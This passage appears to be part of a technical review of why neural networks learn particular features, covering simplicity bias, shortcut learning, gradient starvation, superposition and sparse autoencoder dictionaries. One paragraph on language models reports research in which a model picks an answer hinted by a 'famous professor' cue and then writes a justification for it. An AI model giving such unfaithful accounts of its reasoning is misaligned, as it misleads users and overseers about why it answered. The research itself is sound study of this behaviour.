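All these solutions have the same task error, so the error alone can't determine which one training reaches. Something else that affects the weights must do so, such as a penalty, noise, the starting point or the path the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) takes from it.

Weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights, is the simplest case. In the four-input example, this sum is 3 for the copying layer, about 200 after $Q=\mathrm{diag}(10,\,0.1)$, and 2 for the B-only layer at ±1, so even a very weak penalty favours the B-only layer. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) proves a related result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Rescaling can make the weights arbitrarily large without changing the function, but as the penalty shrinks to zero, the weights that minimise the penalised loss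 approach the smallest weights that achieve the lowest unpenalised loss.

When weight decay is a term in the loss, it is formally part of the training objective, but the penalty does not depend on the labels. Two networks can therefore give the same answers but learn different features if only one is trained with this penalty.

An optimiser can also favour small weights without an explicit penalty, but this depends on where training starts. According to *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization with Reparameterization, Weight Decay, and Adaptive Learning* (2026), analyses of this effect often rely on small initial weights, and training from an arbitrary starting point requires explicit weight decay to find solutions with few nonzero values. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (2026) adds that the effect of weight decay depends on the optimiser, and on whether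 the penalty is part of the loss or shrinks the weights in a separate step.

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the choice of optimiser affects what kind of solution a network learns as well as how fast it learns. They want researchers to design optimisers that produce solutions with particular properties.

### Does ordinary training reach the arbitrary solutions?

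One could object that nobody finds elephants in trained networks. Braun and colleagues had to construct theirs, and they say their analysis ignores how a network would reach a given solution in practice. If gradient descent almost always ends near a minimum-norm solution, the other possible solutions may not matter much.

*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2025) provides good evidence for this reply. Qian and Pehlevan trained 40 recurrent networks, ten at each of four initial weight scales, to report the running total of whichever of two noisy signals a cue indicated. All 40 learned essentially the same solution. They stored the total as a position along a line of nearly stable states, with a separate line for each cue. A linear map could predict one network's activity from another's almost perfectly.

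Qian and Pehlevan then trained more networks, penalizing them when a linear map could predict an ordinary network's activity from theirs. These networks also solved the task, but their activity oscillated. On some of the tasks studied, such alternative solutions did better than ordinary ones in difficult conditions. So the task had other solutions that ordinary training had consistently not produced.

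However, the solution that ordinary training found also included features irrelevant to the task. The strength of the uncued signal remained linearly decodable throughout, whereas estimates of it from the first alternative network were often wrong. Even if training reliably reaches one solution, that solution may retain distinctions the task doesn't need.

Results from other tasks count against the reply. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports several tasks on which networks with identical training settings learned qualitatively different solutions. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also reports several internal structures for the same task and loss function.

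The size of the readout weights may explain part of this disagreement. *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2023) finds that a network with small readout weights needs large activity to produce its output, which ties its main activity patterns to the task. With large readout weights, the task constrains the internal activity less, and chance differences during training can lead networks to different solutions. How much the networks differ also depends on the task.

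The reply is therefore right about elephants, but it doesn't rule out less exotic members of the family, such as the copying layer. Lazy training can end close to that layer. In practice, where the task doesn't determine the features, a trained network often keeps whatever it already preserved of the inputs before training.

Whether an efficient network learns task-aligned features can depend on which quantity is minimised. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, studied linear recurrent networks that had to reproduce a number after a delay. Gradient descent from small weights found a solution close to the one with the smallest weights, which holds the number in a single direction aligned with the readout. Minimising total activity instead produced networks that pass the number along a chain of directions and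 amplify it just before the readout. In these networks, the directions with the most variance during the delay were not the ones with the most influence on the output. The networks were also the most sensitive to noise in their activity, so the link between low activity and robustness in Braun and colleagues' two-layer networks doesn't hold for every kind of network and noise.

### Similarity as the task of reconstructing the input

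In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega treat functional and representational similarity as two versions of the same relation. Two layers are functionally similar for a task if each contains all the information the other has about the answer. They are representationally similar if this holds for the task of reconstructing the input.

Networks that are similar on the reconstruction task must also be similar on every other task whose answer depends only on the input, because each such answer is a coarser description of that input. But networks that agree on a label may still discard different details, so similarity on another task doesn't guarantee similarity on reconstruction.

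Whether one layer "contains" the information in another depends on the maps allowed between them, so the account refers to *usable* information. For example, applying $Q=\mathrm{diag}(10,\,0.1)$ or $Q=\mathrm{diag}(0.1,\,10)$ to the copying layer gives two versions of it. Each version can reconstruct the other perfectly if any linear map is allowed, but explains less than 0.1% of the other's variance if only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling are allowed.

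Almudévar and Ortega tested the account on 58 trained image models, making 12,459 comparisons between layers. To measure functional similarity, they trained a small map from one network's layer to another's and checked how accurate the second network remained when it used the mapped activity. Layers with very similar representations were almost always interchangeable by this measure, but many pairs with dissimilar representations were too. In networks trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, layers were more interchangeable for sorting images into 20 broad categories than into the original classes. Almudévar and Ortega didn't test transformers or compare fully connected networks with convolutional ones.

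On this account, a network can discard less information as its target becomes more detailed, up to a target as detailed as the input. But even a network trained to reconstruct its input could use either of the two rescaled layers, since both contain A and B in full. More detailed targets can therefore force a network to encode more features without determining how prominent each one is.

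## Which feature is learned when several predict the label

In natural data, several features often predict the same label. For example, an animal's species correlates with its shape, its colouring and the places where people photograph it. In many experiments, networks rely more on a feature that is easier to learn, even when it is a worse predictor. If only the objective mattered, they would rely most on the feature that predicts the label best.

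### The order of learning in linear networks

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, solved the equations that describe how a network with two linear layers learns from small random weights. The solution depends on a matrix $\Sigma^{yx}$ that records how strongly each input coordinate goes with each output across the training examples. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into pairs, each with one input direction $v$ and one output direction $u$:

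$$\Sigma^{yx}=\sum_\alpha s_\alpha\,u^\alpha v^{\alpha\top}.$$

The singular value $s$ is the strength of the association between the two directions. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the network learns each pair independently, and its response $a$ to a pair follows

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=2a(s-a),$$

where $\tau$ sets the overall speed. While $a$ is small, it grows like $e^{2st/\tau}$, so the pairs with the largest singular values emerge first. Each response then levels off at $s$. In a network with only one layer of weights, all responses approach their final values at the same relative rate, so the staggered order comes from having two layers.

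In an example from Saxe and colleagues, a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The direction that separates animals from plants accounts for more of the variation in the data than the one that separates birds from fish, so the network learns it first. They compare this with children, who generally learn broad categories before narrow ones.

The same reasoning shows how a worse predictor can get ahead. Suppose the label is 1 or −1, and two features predict it:

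| | Amplitude | Correlation with label | Strength | Squared error if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.36 |
| Feature 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.19 |

Give each feature its own hidden unit, so that the output is $\hat y=a_1x_1+a_2x_2$. From small, balanced weights, each response follows

$$\tau\frac{da_i}{dt}=2a_i\,\mathbb E\left[(y-\hat y)\,x_i\right].$$

At first $\hat y$ is almost zero, so the average on the right is the feature's amplitude times its correlation with the label. Feature 1 therefore grows about 3.6 times as fast as feature 2, although feature 2 is the better predictor. (The time to learn a feature fully also contains a logarithm of its starting size, so the ratio of those times is somewhat different.)

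Learning feature 1 also reduces the error from which the network learns feature 2. If the two features make their mistakes independently, the average for feature 2 falls from 0.9 to 0.32 once the network has learned feature 1, so feature 2 grows at about a third of its original rate. It still keeps growing, and by the end of training it has about twice as much influence on the output as feature 1 because it predicts the label better.

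The outcome is different if both features predict the label perfectly. Once feature 1 has removed the error, no error remains to increase the response to feature 2. If both responses start at 0.0001, feature 2's response reaches only 0.0007, and feature 1 supplies more than 99.9% of the output. The contrast is this large because the features have separate hidden units. If they share hidden units and the network has only one output, the two responses grow together, and feature 2 ends up supplying about 6% of the output.

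Networks that take several kinds of input, such as sound and images, often process each kind separately before combining them. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) describes a "superficial modality preference" in such networks, meaning that the kind of input they learn first need not be the one that reduces the loss most. Feature 1 in the table is an example.

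Newer theory extends the linear results. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) describes training in fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks as a series of moves between saddles, which are plateaus where the loss barely changes. In this account, the network learns solutions that need progressively more hidden units, convolutional kernels or attention heads. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies the first of these moves and proves that when a deep ReLU network leaves its small starting weights by the fastest route, a single direction dominates the weights of its deeper layers.

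### Shape, texture and colour in image networks

Hermann and Lampinen controlled exactly how well each feature in an image predicted the label, and tested which features networks learned. Their Trifeature images each show one of ten shapes with one of ten textures in one of ten colours, at varying positions and angles. Their Navon images show a large letter made of small copies of another letter, where the large letter is the shape and the small ones are the texture. They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, then used linear classifiers to decode each feature from the upper layers.

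Before training, colour was the most decodable feature in the Trifeature images, followed by shape and then texture. Colour was perfectly decodable from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50. In the Navon images, decoders for shape and texture were over 60% accurate on AlexNet's last convolutional layer and about 25% accurate on ResNet-50, compared with about 4% for guessing.

As an earlier section described, training on one feature made it more decodable and partly suppressed the others. Hermann and Lampinen then tested pairs of features that both predicted the label perfectly. After training, colour was much more decodable than shape when those two were paired, and shape was much more decodable than texture when those two were. In both pairs and both architectures, the feature that was more decodable after training had also been more decodable in the untrained network. The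 other feature was sometimes less decodable than before training, even though it predicted every label. In the linear example the suppression is weaker, because the other feature only stops growing.

This suggests that researchers can use an untrained network to predict which features a trained one will prefer. It doesn't prove that decodability before training causes the preference, because there were only three features, and whatever makes colour easy to decode from an untrained network, such as its presence in every pixel of an object, may also make it quick to learn.

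In another experiment, one feature predicted the label perfectly and a second matched the first only some of the time. The networks made the second feature less decodable by about the same amount at most levels of correlation between the two. They made it slightly more decodable only when it was 90% likely to match the first.

Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks on strings of 32 binary digits instead of images. Half of each string contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer could extract, and the other half contained a hard one, which required an XOR calculation. The hard feature matched the label in 90% of examples. A five-layer network could learn the hard feature, because it relied on it when the easy feature was a poor predictor. But when the easy feature matched the label in 80% of examples, the network relied mainly on the easy feature, even though the hard feature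 predicted the label better. The network was trained on only 256 examples, so the result might change with more data.

The easy feature was fairly decodable even when it didn't predict the label, but the hard feature was reliably decodable only when the network used it. The objective therefore seems to affect whether the network represents complex features at all, though simple features can be present regardless.

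Whole representations of networks trained on different Trifeature tasks were again less similar to each other than to those of untrained networks. Networks trained on the same task also differed from each other. Two shape-trained networks had an average similarity of 0.62, about the same as two untrained ones, but two texture-trained networks averaged only 0.41. These comparisons are weaker evidence for the input-similarity account than they appear, because easy features can dominate the similarity measure.

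### Nonlinear features and faint features

A feature can be hard to learn because the network needs a nonlinear calculation to extract it, or because it varies too little in the input. In the linear theory, doubling the amplitude of a faint feature doubles its strength, but an XOR feature has zero strength at any amplitude because it has no linear correlation with any single input coordinate. A network can learn an XOR feature only after its hidden units start to compute something nonlinear.

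Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied the first kind of difficulty. Researchers had often used "simplicity bias", the tendency of training to find simple solutions, to explain why networks generalise well. Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. Their simplest feature was positive for one class and negative for the other. Their complex features were "slabs", in which the two classes alternate along a line, for example in five regions.

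Shah and colleagues measured which features a trained network used by shuffling a feature's values across examples so that it no longer predicted the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones barely changed the network's performance or confidence, even when there were 249 complex features and one simple one. When the researchers removed the simple feature from the data, networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

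The same happened with images that placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit to predict the label, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Networks still relied on the simple feature when it was a worse predictor. In one data set, the simple feature could classify only 95% of examples correctly, while each seven-region slab could classify all of them. Fully connected networks used only the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy on new data. They classified 98–99.9% of their training examples correctly, presumably by memorising many of those the simple feature got wrong, so too little training error remained for them to learn the slabs.

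Shah and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer learns a linear feature rather than a three-region slab, even when the linear feature separates the classes by a much smaller distance. The linear feature is learned because its decision boundary is simpler.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. For each example, they generated two numbers, a less predictive "shortcut" feature and a more predictive "core" feature, and embedded both in a 100-dimensional input. They could separately make a feature more available by multiplying it by a larger constant, or less available by first passing it through random nonlinear layers.

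Shortcut bias is how much more a network relies on the shortcut than the best possible classifier would, since even an ideal classifier should make some use of a weaker predictor. When the shortcut and the core feature were equally predictive, networks relied more on the one with the larger amplitude. With a large enough difference in amplitude, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. In one set of experiments, the shortcut had 64 times the amplitude of the core feature and predicted the label with 85% accuracy, compared with 90% for the core feature. The bias increased with the number of layers and when the core feature was made more nonlinear.

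Linear networks showed little bias, as one would expect from the two-feature example, where the better predictor eventually catches up. A single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce one. For very wide ReLU networks, Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule for which feature the network is more sensitive to. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the amplitudes and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ measure how far apart each feature places the two classes, the sign of

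$$a_1^2\mu_1^2-a_2^2\mu_2^2$$

gives the direction of the preference. For predictivities of 85% and 90%, $\mu$ is about 1.04 and 1.28, so the shortcut needs only about 1.24 times the amplitude of the core feature to be preferred. The rule does not say how strong the preference will be, and the approximation behind it assumes that the features vary little within each class. It also treats the network as a fixed kernel, as in lazy training, so a preference for large-amplitude features doesn't require the representation to change.

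These studies use "simple" and "available" in different ways. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that the literature contains several non-equivalent notions of simplicity, including one based on how rapidly a function varies. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations relied on partly artificial data because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. A feature that is simple by one definition may therefore not be the one a network learns first.

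### Shortcut learning in photographs

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of networks learning shortcuts, which are features that work on the training data and on similar test data but fail when conditions change. For example, image networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, tend to classify objects by texture, whereas people use shape. Hermann and colleagues point out that such a network could mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because the cat's skin is wrinkled.

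A network that uses a shortcut may still encode the other feature. Hermann and Lampinen cite a study in which shape was more decodable than texture from the convolutional layers of an ImageNet network.

Networks may rely on backgrounds partly because backgrounds are large. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. When the circle was much larger, the network relied on it more than an ideal classifier would, even when it was less predictive than the square. They then tested the idea on Waterbirds, a data set in which the kind of bird usually matches the background. They kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive in the training data, accuracy on images where bird and background disagreed fell much further than it would for an ideal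 classifier.

Making the bird larger, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour all improved accuracy on the conflicting images. The objective and the labels stayed the same, so the changes to the images must have altered which feature the network used. These changes also affected networks pretrained on ImageNet.

Availability may depend partly on the labels. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), which measured availability differently, found that a shortcut in Waterbirds became more available as its correlation with the true label increased.

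### Why the better feature may never catch up

Most classifiers train with cross-entropy, a loss that depends on the probability the network gives to the correct label. For a label $y$ of 1 or −1 and an output $\hat y$, an example's influence on the weights is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{y\hat y}}.$$

The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the network's output has magnitude 0.5 when the output is zero but only about 0.007 when $y\hat y$ is 5. Once an easy feature lets the network classify an example confidently, the network learns almost nothing from that example about the other features.

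*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In its demonstration, the researchers brightened all the dog pictures and darkened the cat pictures, and a network trained to tell cats from dogs used only the brightness.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) proved that in networks approximately linear in their weights, when two features overlap in the examples they help to classify, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. In a small experiment, a straight line could barely separate two curved classes of points, and the network learned to separate them along one axis. When the researchers shifted the points slightly so that no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different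 optimiser did not produce the curved boundary for the original points.

Gradient starvation can also be useful. If the strongest features hold for new data as well, ignoring the weaker ones may prevent overfitting.

### Changing the loss

If cross-entropy contributes to the preference, a different loss might weaken it. Pezeshki and colleagues proposed *spectral decoupling*, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared outputs:

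$$\mathcal L=\sum_i\log\left(1+e^{-y_i\hat y_i}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\hat y_i^2.$$

Penalising very confident outputs during training restrains the dominant feature and lets weaker ones grow. In Colored MNIST, the network must tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The digits' colours usually match the label in training but usually contradict it in the test. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training, 68.4% with the penalty and 73.0% for a network trained on grey images.

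The network with the penalty had still learned colour. When only colour was available, both networks scored 9.4%, so both were still relying on it. But the penalty made the network less confident about colour, and when the digit's shape was also available, the network usually relied on the shape instead.

In Colored MNIST, colour matched the label in 80–90% of the training images, while shape matched it in only about 75% because some labels were deliberately wrong. Ordinary training therefore followed the objective when it favoured colour, and the penalty reduced training accuracy from 91.1% to 70.0%. This means Colored MNIST is not a clear case of a network preferring the worse predictor.

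In the other main test, which is closer to the problem of shortcuts, a ResNet-50 had to classify celebrities' hair in photographs as blond or dark. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images, so gender was a potential shortcut. The penalty raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 40.4% to 83.2% but reduced average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. A method that used explicit information about the shortcut reached 87.8% on the worst group.

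Both improvements depended on tuning. For Colored MNIST, the settings for all the methods were chosen using the test conditions, which is usually impossible in practice. For the celebrity images, Pezeshki and colleagues used a modified penalty with four settings. The results show that changing the loss can change which feature a network relies on, but they don't show that this can be done reliably without knowing which shortcut to avoid.

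Other changes to training have had less success. Shah and colleagues tried ensembles, which combine several networks, and adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause mistakes. The resulting networks combined more of the simple features but still did not use the complex ones. For networks with several kinds of input, researchers have tried to balance how fast the network learns from each. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) cites theoretical work in which learning from one input early in training leaves a lasting bias that adjusting the gradients cannot fully correct.

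### Changing the amount of data

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that more data can also reverse the preference. They treat learning as compression, in which the learner prefers the rule that gives the shortest total description of the rule itself and the labels it fails to predict. A complex rule takes longer to describe, but as the number of examples grows, it may shorten the description of the labels by enough to make up for this.

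Suppose a complex rule takes 1,000 bits more to describe than a simple one. If the simple rule is right 95% of the time, correcting its mistakes takes about 0.29 bits per example, so a complex rule that is always right gives a shorter total description after about 3,500 examples. If there were no simple rule and the two labels were equally common, the complex rule would save one bit per example compared with listing the labels, and would give a shorter description after about 1,000 examples. This could help explain why Shah and colleagues' networks ignored slabs that they could learn perfectly well when the simple feature was absent. If both rules are always right, the complex one gives a longer description however much data there is.

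On a partly synthetic benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that networks switched between features in the same order as an ideal compressor. This is evidence that a preference for simple features can be temporary when a complex one predicts better. But if a shortcut holds throughout the training data, it will remain a good rule no matter how many similar examples are added.

### Transformers and language models

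Language models can take shortcuts too. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) cites evidence that a prompt saying a famous professor favours option C can lead a model to choose C, whether or not it is correct, and then justify it. The paper studies this effect in a controlled setting, using models trained on synthetic arithmetic problems with written-out steps. Some problems contain a number that is directly correlated with the answer. Throughout training, the models relied more on skipping steps in those problems than in the full test set.

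Transformers may have an especially strong bias toward simple functions. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), which compares them with fully connected networks on noisy parity problems, cites a 2026 study that used this bias to construct data sets on which transformers fail to learn. It also cites 2025 work on networks whose specialised activation functions bias them toward complex solutions instead, so the bias toward simplicity can be avoided.

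Most of the controlled evidence still comes from small networks and image classifiers. In a large language model, it is much harder to measure how available a feature is in the text or how well it predicts the next word, so researchers can seldom tell whether the model uses one feature rather than another because it is easier to learn or because it is the better predictor.

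## Which features are kept when there are more features than dimensions

Features can compete for space in a layer as well as for influence over a label. A layer with 1,000 units can have at most 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model probably has to track far more people, places and topics than that. Even if the objective rewards all of them, training must either leave some out or let their directions overlap. Overlapping directions let the layer store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, but they also cause some interference between the features.

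### A toy model of storage

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied small networks that have to pass a list of $n$ features through a layer with only $m$ dimensions and then reconstruct the list:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b),\qquad \mathcal L=\mathbb E\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2.$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature. Its length is close to 1 if the network stores the feature and close to 0 if it doesn't. A feature is usually zero, and when active, it takes a random value between 0 and 1. The importance $I_i$ is part of the loss, while how often a feature is active is a property of the data. Researchers can therefore vary the objective and the data separately, which is rarely possible with a real network.

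In one experiment, the networks had 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 30% less important than the one before. Without the ReLU, a network stored the five most important features, however often the features were active. With the ReLU, it did the same if every feature was always active. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them by letting their directions overlap, and the less important features overlapped first.

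At first, the extra features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. When one feature in a pair is active, the output for the other is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero, the correct value. The pair causes errors only when both features are active, which seldom happens if both are rare.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and one hidden dimension. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of sparsity and importance and compared the results with calculated losses for a few candidate arrangements. If we leave out the bias $b$, we can do the comparison by hand. Suppose that each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the other, and that feature 1 is at least as important as feature 2:

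| Arrangement | Weights | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 only | $(1,\,0)$ | $I_2\,p/3$ |
| Opposite directions | $(1,\,-1)$ | $(I_1+I_2)\,p^2/6$ |
| Same direction | $(0.71,\,0.71)$ | $(I_1+I_2)\,(p/6-p^2/8)$ |

The first loss is the price of always reporting feature 2 as zero, since the square of a random number between 0 and 1 averages 1/3. In the second arrangement, the layer holds $x_1-x_2$. If both features are active, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6. Storing both features in opposite directions is therefore better than keeping only feature 1 when

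$$p<\frac{2I_2}{I_1+I_2}.$$

The left side comes from the data and the right side from the objective. With importances of 1 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.18. At $p=0.1$, the loss is 0.0018 if the network stores both features and 0.0033 if it drops feature 2. At $p=0.5$, the loss is 0.046 if it stores both and 0.017 if it drops feature 2, so it should drop feature 2. Raising the importance of feature 2 to 0.5 would raise the threshold to 0.67, and storing both would again give the lower loss. So we need to know both the data and the objective to predict whether the network keeps feature 2.

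The third arrangement stores only the sum of the two features. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved the case without a bias and found that this arrangement can be the best when both features are important and often active. By the formulas in the table, it is the best of the three for equally important features when $p$ is above 4/7, but never for features with importances of 1 and 0.1. McGrath also found that the best weights can differ somewhat from the candidate values, so the inequality is only approximate.

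The threshold also depends on what values the features take. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, works through the same case with features that are either 0 or 1. Two features then cancel completely when both are active, and if they are equally important, representing them in opposite directions is better than dropping one only when $p$ is below 1/2. With values between 0 and 1, the threshold is 1.

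This example also affects what a probe can detect. However rare the features are, the best linear estimate of either one from the layer explains only half of its variance. A ReLU readout explains 89% at $p=0.1$, and the figure approaches 100% as the features become rarer. A researcher who relied on the linear estimate would conclude that the layer only half represents a feature that the next nonlinear step can recover almost perfectly. (A linear classifier with a threshold would do much better, because it is wrong only when both features are active.)

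Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what generalises from their toy model to real networks. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, who replicated the experiment, reported that the boundaries between the arrangements look quite different with other activation functions. But the basic trade-off appears in at least one other model, by Scherlis and colleagues, which uses a quadratic objective. According to the survey by Shi and colleagues, the most important features in that model get dimensions of their own, the least important are dropped, and those in between can share dimensions.

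### Rare features and narrow layers

With more features, frequency also affects how much space each one gets. Elhage and colleagues placed five equally important features in two dimensions, where they formed a regular pentagon. Making one feature more frequent caused the others to move away from it, while making it rarer caused them to move closer. Below a certain frequency, the network dropped it.

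Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, studied the same model with 10,000 equally important features. In their first experiments, the features were also equally frequent, with an average of 50 active at a time. Narrow networks still stored some features at nearly full length and others hardly at all. Because the features did not differ in importance or frequency, which ones a network kept presumably depended on its random initial weights.

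Wider networks kept more features, until at a critical width they kept all of them. Dropping a feature costs the same at any width, whereas storing it causes interference that grows with the number of active features and shrinks as the layer gets wider. If $E$ features are active on average, the critical width grows roughly as

$$m^*\sim E\,\log\frac{n}{E}.$$

For 10,000 features with 50 active, this gives about 265 dimensions, times an unspecified constant. The number of features active at once therefore matters much more than the total number.

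When Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent than others, networks tended to keep the more frequent ones first. These features also took up more of the available dimensions and suffered less interference. Rare features are at a disadvantage partly because, when features share dimensions, other features can produce a false signal on a rare feature's output when it is absent. This error remains as the feature becomes rarer, while the benefit of storing it shrinks.

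A unit that responds to several unrelated features is not proof that a layer has too few dimensions. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which such units formed even though every feature could have had its own dimension. Random initial weights had associated several features with the same unit, and a penalty or noise that favoured sparse activity kept them there.

### Correlated features

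Real features are rarely independent. If an image contains fur, it probably also contains ears. To include such correlations in the two-feature calculation, replace $p^2$ with the probability $p_{12}$ that both features are active, much as Guo and colleagues do for a larger model. If feature 2 is active with probability $p_2$, storing the features in opposite directions is better than dropping feature 2 when

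$$\frac{p_{12}}{p_2}<\frac{2I_2}{I_1+I_2}.$$

The left side is now the probability that feature 1 is active when feature 2 is. Two features that never occur together can share a dimension without increasing the loss, however unequal their importance. If they always occur together, giving them opposite directions is never better than keeping only the more important one. But giving them the same direction adds only $(I_1+I_2)\,p/24$ to the loss, which for equal importances is a quarter of what dropping one adds. The layer then encodes their sum and discards their difference.

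Elhage and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained networks. When there was room, correlated features were at right angles. With less room they lay close together, and with less still they merged into a single direction, the one principal component analysis would find. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. In one experiment with three correlated pairs in two dimensions, rare features formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became more frequent, each pair gradually merged.

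As the input-similarity account would predict, the network merges two features because they usually occur together. But it does so only when it is short of dimensions, and the importance of each feature in the loss affects how the network uses the dimensions it has.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) replaced the artificial features with words. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia text, and a network had to reconstruct this list from a much smaller layer. Overlap between the representations of related words could improve the reconstruction. For example, "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas" because the two words often appear together. The ReLU and a negative bias suppressed many of the false positives that the overlap would otherwise cause.

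The network hardly stored some words individually. It reconstructed "Beatles" and the band members' surnames fairly well in ordinary text, explaining over half their variance, but failed almost entirely when one of them was the only word in the input. In 81% of the test passages that mentioned the Beatles, the surrounding words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles". Whether such a network has "kept" the feature depends on whether we count information it infers from context.

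With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed distinct clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. They attribute this to the size of the weights each solution needs. Storing $d$ words separately and filtering out the interference requires squared weights that sum to about $d$, while keeping only the $m$ main patterns of co-occurrence requires a sum of $m$. For 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the sums are about 10,000 and 200. Weight decay therefore favours an arrangement that follows the correlations in the input when every word is a target, whereas in the four-input example it favoured dropping the task-irrelevant attribute.

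The same network arranged the months in a circle, because each month appears most often with its neighbours in the calendar. Researchers have found similar circles in language models. But the network was trained to reconstruct its input, so these experiments can't show whether correlations between words would have the same effect under an objective that didn't reward reconstruction.

Correlations can also make the arrangement more consistent across networks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the angles between class directions in ten networks trained from different random seeds. For six classes in two dimensions, the average correlation between two networks' sets of angles was only 0.18 when the inputs were uncorrelated, so the arrangement was largely random. The average rose to 0.47 when the inputs were correlated in pairs and 0.92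 when the correlations were global. For 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the corresponding figures were 0.17, 0.25 and 0.80.

But an orderly arrangement doesn't always come from the inputs. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another, such as north-west. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated in the data. The network's representations still contained a map. A linear probe trained on some of the cities explained 98% of the variance in the coordinates of the others.

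The network used this map. When the researchers kept only the directions that encoded the coordinates, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 93.2%. When they removed those directions instead, accuracy fell to 22.4%, about what guessing among four quadrants would give. The objective can therefore produce a geometric arrangement that isn't apparent from the inputs. To tell whether the objective or the inputs produced a circle or a map, Prieto and colleagues recommend checking whether the arrangement matches how often the features occur together.

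### How often a concept must occur to appear in a dictionary

Researchers can't directly check which features a real language model has dropped, but they can check which concepts have a feature in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained three such dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model Anthropic released in 2024. The dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. In the largest, 65% of the latents were "dead", meaning they never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens.

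Templeton and colleagues searched for each concept by giving the model a phrase that named it and taking the five latents most active on the last token. The model then described each latent from the text that activated it, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. The researchers tested 100–200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They compared the results with how often each concept's name occurred in text similar to the dictionary's training data.

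Common concepts almost always had a latent, while rare ones often had none. Concepts became more likely than not to have one at a similar frequency in each category, slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was a little under one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, finding a latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take roughly a billion live latents.

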